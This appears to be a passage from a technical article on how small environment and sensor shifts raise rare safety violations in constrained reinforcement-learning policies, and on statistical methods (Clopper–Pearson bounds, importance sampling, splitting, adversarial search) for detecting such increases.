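If expected cost equals the budget, any shift that raises expected cost breaks the constraint, however small. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a policy chooses between two actions from the starting state. Each action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that gives neither. In the simulator, the first action reaches the rewarding state with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.50. In reality, both probabilities are 0.01 higher. The budget equals the expected cost of the first action in the simulator, so the best policy there always takes that action, and it goes over budget in reality.

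The construction works for arbitrarily small differences between simulator and reality. But with these numbers, expected cost and expected return each rise by only 2%. The constraint fails after a tiny shift because the policy has already used its whole budget. Violations multiply only if they are also rare and occur where the shift greatly changes probabilities, as in the speed example.

Tempting policies also explain how return can rise while safety gets worse. Under an observation shift, the policy and its faulty sensor act together as another policy in the same environment. If this combined policy earns more than the optimal one, it is a tempting policy and must break the constraint. A stronger motor changes the dynamics instead, but in the speed example it has the same effect as a policy that commands a higher speed.

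Trained policies rarely have costs exactly equal to their budget. In Tetteh and Fleming's PointGoal1 runs, some mean costs were above the budget and others were below it. Liu and colleagues trained policies with expected costs close to zero, yet small, carefully chosen errors in the observations made them unsafe.

A low expected cost shows that a policy seldom enters unsafe states in the nominal environment, but not how close it comes to them. A robot that always travels at 99% of the speed limit has an expected cost of zero, yet a 2% stronger motor takes it over the limit in every episode. One of the tasks that Liu and colleagues used rewards running around a circle that extends beyond the safe region. A policy can earn more by staying near the edge of that region, even if it never crosses it.

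Training can also favour actions whose dangers the simulator understates. As and colleagues warn of this in *domain randomisation*, which trains a policy in many simulated environments with different physical properties. Suppose a simulator overstates a car's grip on gravel and understates it on asphalt by the same amount, so that the errors cancel on average over all surfaces. In simulation, fast cornering looks safer than it really is on gravel and more dangerous than it really is on asphalt, so the trained policy does more of it on gravel. The errors therefore don't cancel over the corners that the policy takes fast.

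### How risk builds up over an episode

The speed example treats each episode as one random draw, but a real episode may have a thousand steps. Let the *hazard* $h$ be the probability that a step contains a violation, given that no earlier step did. If the hazard is the same at each of $T$ steps, the violation probability for the episode is

$$p=1-(1-h)^T .$$

Over 1,000 steps, a hazard of one in ten million per step gives a violation probability $p$ of about 0.0001. While $p$ is small, it is roughly $Th$, the number of steps times the hazard per step, so a shift that multiplies the hazard by ten also multiplies $p$ by about ten. The same shift multiplies $p$ by less when violations are already common. If the hazard rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, $p$ rises from 9.5% to 63%, less than sevenfold.

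Return responds differently because it is a sum. Suppose the reward at each step has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the steps are independent. Over 1,000 steps, the mean return is 1,000 and its standard deviation is about 32, or 3% of the mean, because good and bad steps largely cancel. Losing the reward from one step lowers the episode's return by about 0.1%. Safety violations don't cancel this way, because a single step over a safety limit makes the whole episode a violation.

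Long episodes also require each step to be safer, which puts violations further into the tail. If the noise is normal and independent across steps, keeping $p$ at 0.0001 over 1,000 steps requires the limit to be 5.2 standard deviations from the mean at each step, compared with 3.72 for a single-step episode. A shift of half a standard deviation toward the limit at every step then makes violations 13 times as common, compared with 6.4 times for a single step.

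Neighbouring steps are rarely independent. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) simulated a car merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept changing, and violations came in sparse bursts. When unsafe steps cluster, fewer episodes contain one than if the same number were spread out independently, so the constant-hazard formula overstates $p$.

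A shift too small to notice at one step can also become substantial over an episode. If the policy and starting conditions stay the same, the KL divergence between episodes is the sum of the average divergences at each step. A difference of 0.00001 nats per step adds up to 0.01 nats over 1,000 steps. If a violation has probability 0.0001, a divergence of 0.00001 nats can multiply that probability by at most about 1.5, while a divergence of 0.01 nats can multiply it by at most about 38.

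Suppose a robot moves sideways by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of one millimetre. Over 1,000 steps, these movements partly cancel, and its final position has a standard deviation of 32 millimetres. A constant push in one direction adds up. A push of 0.0045 millimetres per step, which corresponds to 0.00001 nats, moves the average final position by 4.5 millimetres, or 0.14 standard deviations. A push of 0.032 millimetres per step, about 3% of the noise in a single step, moves it by a full standard deviation, the same shift that made collisions 33 times as common in the braking example.

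This robot never corrects its course. If its policy removed 10% of any sideways deviation at each step, the larger push would move its average position by only 0.14 standard deviations of its position, instead of 1. A policy that corrects its own errors can keep a small shift from building up, as long as its corrections still suit the environment.

### How one error leads to others

A policy chooses actions that worked in the nominal environment. Tomashevskiy describes the period just after the dynamics change, when the policy still acts as it did before. A car that learned to brake on dry roads may enter a wet bend faster than it ever did in training. Its network had little training at that speed, so its next action may also be poor and take the car into even less familiar states.

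More training in the same environment doesn't solve this. A car may need to start braking 40 metres before a bend on a dry road and 60 metres before it on a wet one. If the policy receives only position and speed, it can't tell the two roads apart. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove that in such cases a policy must lose reward in at least one of the two environments, however much data it has. They add that the same problem affects safety when the actions that satisfy the constraint differ between environments. To fix this, they estimate the environment from recent experience and give that estimate to the policy.

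When an environment shift changes the policy's observations, the policy may take an action that would be right in a different state. For example, if a range sensor overestimates distance at every step, a robot can keep approaching a wall without correcting its course.

### The simulation lemma

The standard result on how such errors accumulate is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It compares the value of one policy in two environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for episodes of fixed length. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the reward function stays the same. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two environments' next-state distributions, over all states. Then the change in expected return satisfies

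$$\big|\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[R]\big|\le \delta\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

At each step, the shift diverts at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes from their original course. After $t$ steps, it has diverted at most a fraction $t\delta$, and each diverted episode can lose at most 1 unit of reward per step. Adding up these losses gives the bound, which grows with the square of the episode's length.

Lobel and Parr show that this argument overcounts, because a shift cannot divert the same episode twice. At least a fraction $(1-\delta)^t$ of the probability is still the same after $t$ steps, which gives the tighter bound

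$$\big|\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[R]\big|\le T-\frac{1-(1-\delta)^T}{\delta}.$$

The same overlap limits the violation probability, which can rise by at most $1-(1-\delta)^T$. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the limits are:

| $\delta$ per step | Largest change in return, original lemma | Largest change in return, Lobel and Parr | Largest rise in violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5% | 4.8% | 9.5 percentage points |
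| 0.001 | 50% | 37% | 63 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 500% | 90% | almost 100 percentage points |

The changes in return are percentages of the maximum return, 1,000, so the original lemma's limit of 500% carries no information.

Lobel and Parr's bound is the tightest possible in general, because they give an example that reaches it. In the nominal environment, an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. After the shift, it has a probability $\delta$ at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave. If that state is a crash and $\delta=0.0001$, the probability of a crash over 1,000 steps rises from zero to 9.5%, while expected return falls by 4.8%.

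Most shifts do less damage than this, partly because $\delta$ is the error in the worst state, which the policy may never visit. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the error over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in one of the two environments. This gives a better estimate of the effect on return, but it can hide a safety risk. Suppose a simulator is perfect except in one of every 10,000 states that a policy visits, where its error is 0.1. The average error is 0.00001, even if those states come just before a collision.

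### Why additive bounds reveal little about ratios

Other bounds measure the shift by how far a physical property of the environment has changed, such as friction or traffic density. They assume *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most a constant $L$ times that amount. Tomashevskiy gives a bound of this kind, with a proof sketch, for the probability of being in an unsafe state at a given step:

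$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation after the shift})\le\alpha+L\,\Delta .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the violation probability before the shift, $\Delta$ is the size of the shift, and $L$ measures how sensitive violations are to it. The bound assumes the dynamics and the safety cost are Lipschitz continuous.

Dividing by $\alpha$ shows that the violation ratio is at most $1+L\Delta/\alpha$. As with total variation, the bound adds the same amount whatever the starting probability, so the limit on the ratio loosens as violations become rarer.

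The constant $L$ makes the limit even looser because it has to cover the steepest change anywhere. In the braking example, the collision probability changes fastest when the wall is at the average stopping point, by about 0.4 per standard deviation. With $L=0.4$, the limit allows a shift of half a standard deviation to raise a probability of 0.0001 to 0.20, a 2,000-fold increase, while the actual increase is 6.4-fold. A constant that covers only the range between the old and new stopping points would reduce the limit to 12-fold, but a developer would already need to know the shape of the tail to calculate it.

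Bounds on expected cost have the same additive form. Liu and colleagues prove one for errors in observations, in which $L$ measures how strongly a change in observation alters the policy's action probabilities. Suppose the observation error can change those probabilities by at most 0.001 in total variation, the cost at each step is at most 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The bound then allows expected cost to exceed the budget by about 28, out of a maximum discounted cost of 100. They also derive a bound for an error at a single step, which includes the largest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. They conclude from this that a policy should keep a safe distance from such states. But with a discount factor of 0.99, that probability adds at most 1 to a term that is already 99, so the bound is nearly the same whether or not the policy keeps its distance.

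Additive bounds are more useful for deciding how much margin to leave. In a bound from As and colleagues, the real expected cost is at most the simulated cost plus a multiple of the average mismatch between simulator and reality. Their method adds an estimate of this mismatch term to the cost during training, so a policy that stays within budget in the simulator should also do so in reality, if the estimate is large enough. The same approach works for a violation probability. If the limit is 1% and the added term $L\Delta$ is 0.5%, a policy with a violation probability of 0.5% in training still meets the limit after the shift. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the bound cannot guarantee that even a policy that never fails in training will meet it, because $L\Delta$ alone is 50 times the limit.

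For limits that strict, a designer needs a bound that shrinks with the original probability, such as the Rényi bound of Atar and colleagues.

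## How many trials does it take to see a rare violation become more common?

In the braking example, the collision probabilities are known, but in practice a developer has to estimate them by running episodes and counting collisions. At the shifted probability of 0.00064, a test of 1,000 episodes has a 53% chance of containing no collision. At the original 0.0001, the chance is 90%. If the developer runs 1,000 episodes in each environment, there is a 48% chance that neither test contains a collision, even though collisions are 6.4 times as common in the shifted environment.

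### What a clean test rules out

A test without violations still puts an upper bound on the violation probability. The usual 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which $n$ independent episodes would all be safe only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes n episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 100 clean episodes, the violation probability could still be 3%. To show that it is below 0.0001, a developer needs about 30,000 clean episodes. A policy with half that probability has only a 22% chance of producing them.

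When a test does contain violations, the *Clopper–Pearson interval* applies the same reasoning. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of $p$ that gives a 2.5% chance of $k$ or fewer violations in $n$ episodes, and the lower end is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of $k$ or more. Suppose there is one collision in 10,000 episodes before a shift and six in 10,000 after it. The 95% intervals, 0.0000025 to 0.00056 and 0.00022 to 0.0013, overlap. If collisions were equally common in both environments, seven collisions would still split at least this unevenly about one time in eight.

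A simpler textbook method, the Wald interval, extends a multiple of the estimated standard error either side of the observed rate. With no violations, that error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a procedure for accepting or rejecting policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect, uses Clopper–Pearson bounds. It calculates how many episodes it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. The test needs 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail.

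These calculations require independent episodes, so a thousand steps of one episode do not count as a thousand trials. They also apply only to the policy the developer tested. GS and colleagues trained one policy for each algorithm and task, from a single random seed. Another seed could produce a policy with a different failure probability, and more episodes of the first policy would not reveal that difference.

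### Comparing two environments

A comparison needs enough episodes to separate two uncertain estimates. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the violation probabilities before and after a shift. A common target is 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard approximation for the number of episodes in each environment is

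$$n\approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

For 0.0001 and 0.00064, this gives about 20,000 episodes per environment. They would contain about two collisions before the shift and 13 after it. The number of episodes grows in proportion to how rare the violation is:

| Violation probability before | Episodes per environment to detect a doubling | Episodes per environment to detect a 6.4-fold rise |
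|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,300 | 190 |
| 0.0001 | 235,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.000001 | 23.5 million | 2 million |

Return is much easier to measure. If its standard deviation is 10% of its mean, detecting a 1% change takes about 1,600 episodes per environment. A test of that size can confirm that return has held up and still be too small to detect the rise in collisions. Return can't serve as a warning sign either, because it falls by only 0.05% in the braking example. Detecting a fall that small would take about 540,000 episodes per environment, far more than counting the collisions directly.

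Using the same random numbers in both environments slightly reduces the number of episodes needed. If every episode that ended in a collision before the shift still does afterwards, about 14,600 pairs of episodes are enough, instead of 20,000.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* when they tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. They trained five versions, and the median one fell once every 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, they needed over 300,000 random test episodes, more than the training had taken. They also compared 50 policies from different points in training, but 36 never fell during random testing, so the test could not rank those 36.

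### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes violations common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. For the braking car, it works as follows:

1. Choose a *proposal distribution* $q$ that produces many collisions, such as a normal distribution centred on the wall instead of 3.72 standard deviations short of it.
2. Draw stopping points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from $q$. About half of them are collisions.
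3. Give each collision the weight $f(x)/q(x)$, where $f$ is the density in the environment of interest. This likelihood ratio is about 0.001 at the wall and 0.000024 one standard deviation beyond it.
4. Add up the weights of the collisions and divide by $n$, counting the safe runs as zero.

The expected value of this estimate equals the collision probability under $f$, as long as $q$ can produce every collision that $f$ can. With this proposal, 420 runs give a standard error of 10% of the true probability, while ordinary sampling needs a million runs for the same precision.

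In a long episode, the tester changes the random disturbances at each step, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, show that the tester does not need a formula for the dynamics, because the dynamics appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight and cancel. To compute the weight, the tester divides each disturbance's normal probability by its proposal probability and multiplies these ratios over all steps. But the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of disturbances unless the proposal is well designed.

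A proposal can also miss a whole type of violation. Delecki and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated pendulum that fell to the left or right in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes. One common method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average but varied so little between trials that they looked reliable. Their method chose disturbances according to the pendulum's current state and found both kinds of fall. With 50,000 episodes per trial, its average error was 6%, compared with 81% for ordinary sampling. The reference value came from 10 million ordinary episodes with about 200 falls, so it was uncertain by about 7%.

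Language models present the same difficulty. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) weights failures from a version of a model that fails more often, but notes that this can miss failures the altered version rarely produces. It therefore uses the weighted estimate to check another estimate, which extrapolates the failure rate along a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

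### Old weights in a new environment

Importance weights are correct only for the environment whose density is in the numerator. Suppose the car's tyre wears, and the tester draws stopping points from the same proposal but keeps the weights for the original tyre. The estimate then stays at 0.0001 and does not show the 6.4-fold rise, however many runs the tester adds.

The correct weights use the shifted density, so for the car, the tester multiplies each old weight by the likelihood ratio between the two environments, $L(x)=e^{0.5x-0.125}$. With the same 420 stopping points, the tester can then estimate the new probability, 0.00064, about as precisely as the old one. This requires knowing exactly how the distribution has changed, which a developer worried about an unknown shift does not.

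The old weights remain correct after some shifts. If the tester controls only the wind, and the brakes weaken while gusts stay as common as before, the weights still correct for the extra gusts, but the tester must rerun the episodes because the recorded outcomes came from the stronger brakes. The old proposal may also concentrate on the wrong gusts. If weak brakes cause collisions in mild weather that the proposal rarely produces, a few of these collisions will carry very large weights, and a small test may contain none of them.

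A *defensive mixture* limits this problem by drawing some of the runs from the normal distribution of conditions. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use one to test whether a car following another can brake in time. They took a set of starting conditions calculated to be safe with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second squared, and tested it with brakes that manage only 3. They first searched for the conditions in which the car with weak brakes crashed, then concentrated the proposal on them, so neither the proposal nor the outcomes depended on the stronger brakes.

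If half of the runs come from the normal distribution, no weight can exceed 2. Clopper–Pearson intervals do not apply to weighted outcomes, so Dietrich and colleagues derive a different bound that depends on the variance of the weighted outcomes and the largest possible weight. In their braking test, the gap between this bound and the true failure probability shrank almost in proportion to $1/n$, compared with about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for ordinary sampling. The advantage depends on finding violations. With a maximum weight of 2 and no violations in the sample, the 95% bound is about $17/n$, nearly six times the $3/n$ given by the rule of three.

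### A walking robot and a robot arm

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to evaluate a simulated four-legged robot controlled by an RL policy. The robot failed if it fell, collided hard, got stuck or ran out of time. A neural network scored 10,000 possible bumps and dips in the ground for risk, and the test sampled the riskier ones more often.

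The original policy failed in an estimated 3.58 of every 10,000 episodes. After more training on risky terrain, and with a rule for switching between the old and new policies, the estimate fell to 1.47. Each estimate came from about 120,000 weighted episodes. The same number of ordinary episodes would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy, but the risky terrain produced at least 681. Even with more failures, an estimate can be imprecise if the weights are very uneven. Importance sampling was useful here but not essential, because the formula for comparing two probabilities gives about 89,000 ordinary episodes per policy for an 80% chance of separating the two rates.

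It mattered more for a physical robot arm, where He and colleagues could run only 50 trials per policy. The arm had learned to put a banana on a plate by imitating demonstrations. Its estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%). The weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials were worth only about 12 equally weighted ones. The intervals also don't account for any error in the network that scored the risks.

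### Splitting

*Splitting* breaks a rare violation into a series of more common steps. Suppose a robot drifts towards a ledge, and the tester marks three lines on the way. If 10% of episodes reach the first line, 10% of those reach the second, and so on to the ledge, the violation probability is $0.1^4=0.0001$.

The tester runs 1,000 episodes and saves the simulator's state whenever the robot crosses the first line. About 100 episodes get that far. The tester then starts 1,000 new runs from those saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and counts how many reach the second line. After two more rounds, the tester multiplies the four fractions to estimate the violation probability. If the runs in each round were independent, the standard error would be about 19% of the true value after 4,000 runs, most of them shorter than a full episode. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 episodes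 for the same precision.

Splitting suits comparisons between environments because the tester runs the shifted environment directly and needs no likelihood ratio. A 6.4-fold rise in violations could appear as a rise from 10% to 15.9% in the chance of passing each of the four stages. About 130 runs per stage in each environment would be enough to detect it if the runs were independent. Real runs are less informative because many start from the same few saved states.

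The method needs a measure of how close the robot is to a violation. Uesato and colleagues rejected the method for their humanoid because their test recorded only whether the robot fell. Distance from the ledge would be a misleading measure if the robot usually goes over after a sudden motor fault far from it, because runs that start close to the ledge will rarely include this accident. A shift can make a good measure misleading in the same way, by adding a new route to the violation. A tester can copy the state of a simulator, but a physical robot can't resume from the middle of a fall with its exact speed and position.

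### Adversarial search

*Adversarial search* looks for conditions that cause a violation. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would make a policy fail. The final policy failed too rarely to provide enough training data, so they used failures from earlier in the policy's training. They then drew many random starting conditions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. The median search took 33 episodes to find a fall by the humanoid, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car, it took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000.

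A search like this can show that a violation is possible, but it doesn't measure the violation's probability. If it finds a crash within 33 episodes both before and after a shift, we still don't know the ratio between the two violation rates. Delecki and colleagues add that such searches tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, particularly after a shift. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor is not enough when new failures look nothing like the ones it learned from.

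They also added importance weights, which turned the search into an estimate of the failure probability. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate that probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. That is precise enough to tell a very unreliable policy from a reliable one, but not to detect a 6.4-fold rise, because two estimates of the same probability, each within a factor of three, can differ almost ninefold.

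### Testing many shifts at once

A developer rarely knows which shift will occur, so a thorough evaluation covers many. Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If none of 20 shifts has any effect and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For 20 shifts, each test uses a level of 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% even if the tests are not independent. Detecting the rise from 0.0001 to 0.00064 then takes about 38,000 episodes per environment instead of 20,000, or about 800,000 in total across the 20 shifted environments and the nominal one.

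The same correction guards against wrongly concluding that a setting is safe. For a grid of nine noise settings, GS and colleagues allow a 10% chance that any of their upper bounds is too low, so they allow each bound a ninth of that chance. A test with no failures then needs 88 episodes at each setting, instead of 45, to show a failure rate of at most 5%.

Reporting only the worst result, without correcting for the number of shifts tested, can show a large increase where none exists. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 episodes under each of 20 harmless shifts, and the probability of a violation is 0.0001 per episode under every shift. There is an 86% chance that at least one shift produces a violation. The estimated probability for that shift is then at least 0.001, ten times the true value. Running new episodes under the same shift and excluding the original ones from the estimate removes this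 bias.

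## What happens to violations and return when sensors are slightly wrong?

A few hundred test episodes can reveal an increase in violations only if it is large. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found increases that large by adding small errors to trained policies' observations without changing the simulated environment.

The experiments used two tasks, each with a car, a drone and a four-legged robot called an ant. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward by moving fast between two boundaries. Each step outside the boundaries adds 1 to the cost, and so does each step above a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region, and each step outside the region adds 1 to the cost. Episodes last 100 to 300 steps, and the cost budget is 5.

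The policies came from PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used algorithm that penalizes cost and raises the penalty while cost is over budget. Observation errors could change each number the policy received by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. Each result averages five training runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

### Random noise

Of these tests, uniform random noise is closest to ordinary sensor error. At each step, it changes every number in the observation by a random amount within the permitted range.

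| Task | Return without noise | Return with noise | Mean cost without noise | Mean cost with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 553 | 0.16 | 16.7 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 347 | 0 | 20.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 700 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 404 | 1.3 | 29.6 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 659 | 4.6 | 14.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 184 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

In Car-Run, mean cost rose about 100-fold while return fell by 1.5%. In Drone-Run, cost rose from zero to four times the budget, and return did not fall. All six policies met the budget on average without noise, but only the two ant policies still met it with noise.

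The Run results are probably due to the policies moving just below the speed limit. Noise causes small changes in speed that largely cancel out in the distance covered, but not in the cost.

The other tasks fit the pattern less well. Car-Circle lost almost 10% of its return and Drone-Circle 7%, so a developer might have noticed those changes. Ant-Circle hardly changed, and Ant-Run's cost rose by only 70%. The size of the errors alone does not explain why the ant was less affected, because the ant's and the drone's errors were both half as large as the car's.

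### From mean cost to violation probability

These costs are average counts of unsafe steps, so they don't show how many episodes exceeded the limit on unsafe steps. If the standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report describe the spread between individual episodes, they narrow the possible range for that number.

In Car-Run without noise, the mean cost is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.36. Costs are whole numbers, so an episode over budget has a cost of at least 6. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 0.4% of the test episodes can have exceeded the budget. With noise, the standard deviation is 6.2, and by the same inequality at most 22% of episodes stayed within budget. At least 78% therefore exceeded it, around 200 times the 0.4% maximum without noise. By the same calculation, at least 77% of Drone-Run episodes exceeded the budget with noise, compared with none without it.

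The underlying ratio is less certain because there were only 250 test episodes. Even with no violations in those episodes, the violation probability could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, which would make the ratio for Car-Run about 65. For Ant-Run, the inequality gives only upper bounds on the share of episodes over budget, 6% before the noise and 12% after it, so we can't tell whether violations became more common.

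### Errors chosen for their effect

Liu and colleagues also searched for the most harmful errors within the same range. They used the *critics* from training, neural networks that predict the future reward and cost of an action. At each step, one search adjusted the observation to make the policy choose the action with the highest predicted cost. A second maximised predicted reward, and a third minimised it. Each cell in the table gives the return, then the mean cost.

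| Task | No error | Reward-minimising | Cost-maximising | Reward-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 0.16 | 497, 0 | 625, 184 | 625, 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 0 | 265, 0 | 340, 79 | 359, 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 1.3 | 498, 0.03 | 693, 66 | 714, 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 1.3 | not reported | 248, 39 | 296, 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, 4.6 | not reported | 153, 24 | 122, 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 4.5 | 68, 1.2 | 186, 67 | 232, 81 |

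An episode of Car-Run has 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means the car was breaking a limit for most of the episode. The reward-maximising errors made it drive faster, which raised its return by 11%. Reward-minimising errors of the same size lowered its return by 11% and removed the few violations it had. Under the reward-maximising errors, the policy and its sensors together became a tempting policy, which is one that gets a higher return than any policy that satisfies the constraint.

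A developer who monitored return would be warned about the wrong errors. Liu and colleagues point out that engineers usually set a lower limit on task performance and rarely an upper one. A lower limit could catch the reward-minimising errors, which leave the car safe, but would miss the reward-maximising ones.

Return did not hold steady on every task. On Drone-Circle, the sensor errors meant to maximise reward cut return by 83%. The search for these errors maximises a critic's prediction one step at a time, and the critic may predict badly in states the drone rarely visited during training. Cost still rose to four times the budget, but anyone watching would also have seen the drone failing at its task.

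The safety cost under chosen errors also depended on the training algorithm. In Car-Run, Liu and colleagues applied cost-maximising errors to policies from three other algorithms, one of them with four settings. The two policies with the highest returns without errors, 561 and 545, had mean costs of 184 and 168 with them. The other five had returns between 435 and 530 without errors and costs between 23 and 90 with them. This fits the idea that faster policies leave less margin, but we can't separate the effect of speed from other differences using seven policies from four algorithms.

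*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) presents evidence that an attacker without access to the policy can use prerecorded safe demonstrations alone to construct sensor errors that make the controller unsafe. Because these errors are chosen deliberately, the results should not be used to forecast the effects of ordinary noise or an ageing sensor.

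### Why the direction of an error matters

Sensor errors chosen by an attacker do more damage than random errors of the same size because they all push the robot the same way. Suppose a robot's speed command is the sum of 30 sensor readings, each of which can be wrong by up to 0.05. If the attacker makes every reading 0.05 too high, the command rises by 1.5. If the errors are instead independent and uniformly distributed, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.16. An error of 1.5 is about 9.5 standard deviations, so random noise would practically never produce it. The attacker can also repeat it at every step.

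A constant sensor bias lies between the two. Nobody has chosen it for its effect, but it pushes the robot the same way at every step. A speed sensor that always reads 2% too low would make a robot exceed its limit, much as the stronger motor did in the earlier example, while one that reads 2% too high would make the robot slower and safer.

Sensor errors that change a policy's behaviour the most can be less dangerous than random noise. Liu and colleagues tested errors chosen to change the policy's action probabilities as much as possible, without regard to reward or cost. In Car-Circle, these errors reduced return by 59%, but mean cost was only 4.9, compared with 29.6 under random noise. The car may have performed too badly to spend much time near the edge of the safe region. When the errors occurred only in the tenth of states with the highest predicted cost, return recovered to 407 and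 mean cost rose to 21.9. Drone-Run showed the opposite pattern, with a mean cost of 48 when errors occurred everywhere and 1.8 when they occurred only in risky states.

The size of a sensor error can also be a poor guide to its effect on task performance. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot policy that works from camera images and written instructions. Blur changed the images by 13% and cut performance to a third of its normal level, while a change in brightness altered the images seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance.

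### Later tests that count violations

In more recent experiments, GS and colleagues measured violation probabilities directly, running 10,000 episodes in each setting. They counted an episode as a violation if its cost exceeded 100, four times the training budget of 25. They scaled the random noise to the full range of each sensor reading, and the lowest noise level was 5% of that range.

At that level of uniform noise, the return of a policy trained on PointGoal with TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a cost penalty to another standard algorithm, fell from 21.7 to 3.6. Its violation probability rose from 2.1% to 8.2%, yet its mean cost fell from 29.3 to 26.1. Someone checking only mean cost would have seen an improvement, even though serious violations had become about four times as common. The robot may have moved around less effectively and so met fewer hazards in most episodes, but stayed in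 a hazard for longer in a few.

The next table gives the results for all four algorithms on PointGoal and on CarGoal, a similar task with a car. PPO and TRPO had no safety constraint.

| Task | Algorithm | Violations without noise | Violations with 5% uniform noise | Violation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | PPO | 10.6% | 24.7% | 2.3 |
| PointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 2.0% | 15.5% | 7.7 |
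| PointGoal | TRPO | 12.3% | 23.7% | 1.9 |
| PointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.1% | 8.2% | 3.9 |
| CarGoal | PPO | 19.5% | 15.3% | 0.8 |
| CarGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 3.7% | 14.7% | 3.9 |
| CarGoal | TRPO | 19.7% | 19.4% | 1.0 |
| CarGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3.0% | 11.7% | 3.9 |

The constrained policies had the larger ratios in every case, partly because they started with fewer violations. They remained safer than the unconstrained ones, but by a much smaller margin. On CarGoal, PPO broke the limit about five times as often as PPO-Lagrangian without noise, but the two were almost equal with noise. Each ratio comes from a single trained policy.

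On a task where an ant must run without exceeding a speed limit, the same noise eliminated violations. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy's return fell from 2,863 to −45, and it never violated the limit in 10,000 episodes. Even the unconstrained PPO policy, which had violated the limit in 97.5% of episodes, stopped doing so. The ant stayed under the limit because it could barely walk, so the low violation rate doesn't show that the controller is useful or safe.

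GS and colleagues got a result closer to the pattern in Car-Run when they applied much milder errors to the ant. These were bounded errors from a test designed to be adversarial but without access to the policy's network. For the TRPO-Lagrangian policy, the results were:

| Largest observation error | Return | Mean cost | Violations in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,881 | 29.8 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 2,790 | 37.2 | 1 |
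| 0.06 | 2,539 | 48.8 | 48 |

At an error of 0.06, return was 12% lower and mean cost 64% higher than with no error. Violations rose from 0 to 48, so the exact ratio is undefined, but dividing the lower confidence limit for 48 by the upper limit for 0 gives a ratio of at least about 12. Doubling the error from 0.03 to 0.06 raised the loss of return from 3% to 12% and the number of violations from 1 to 48.

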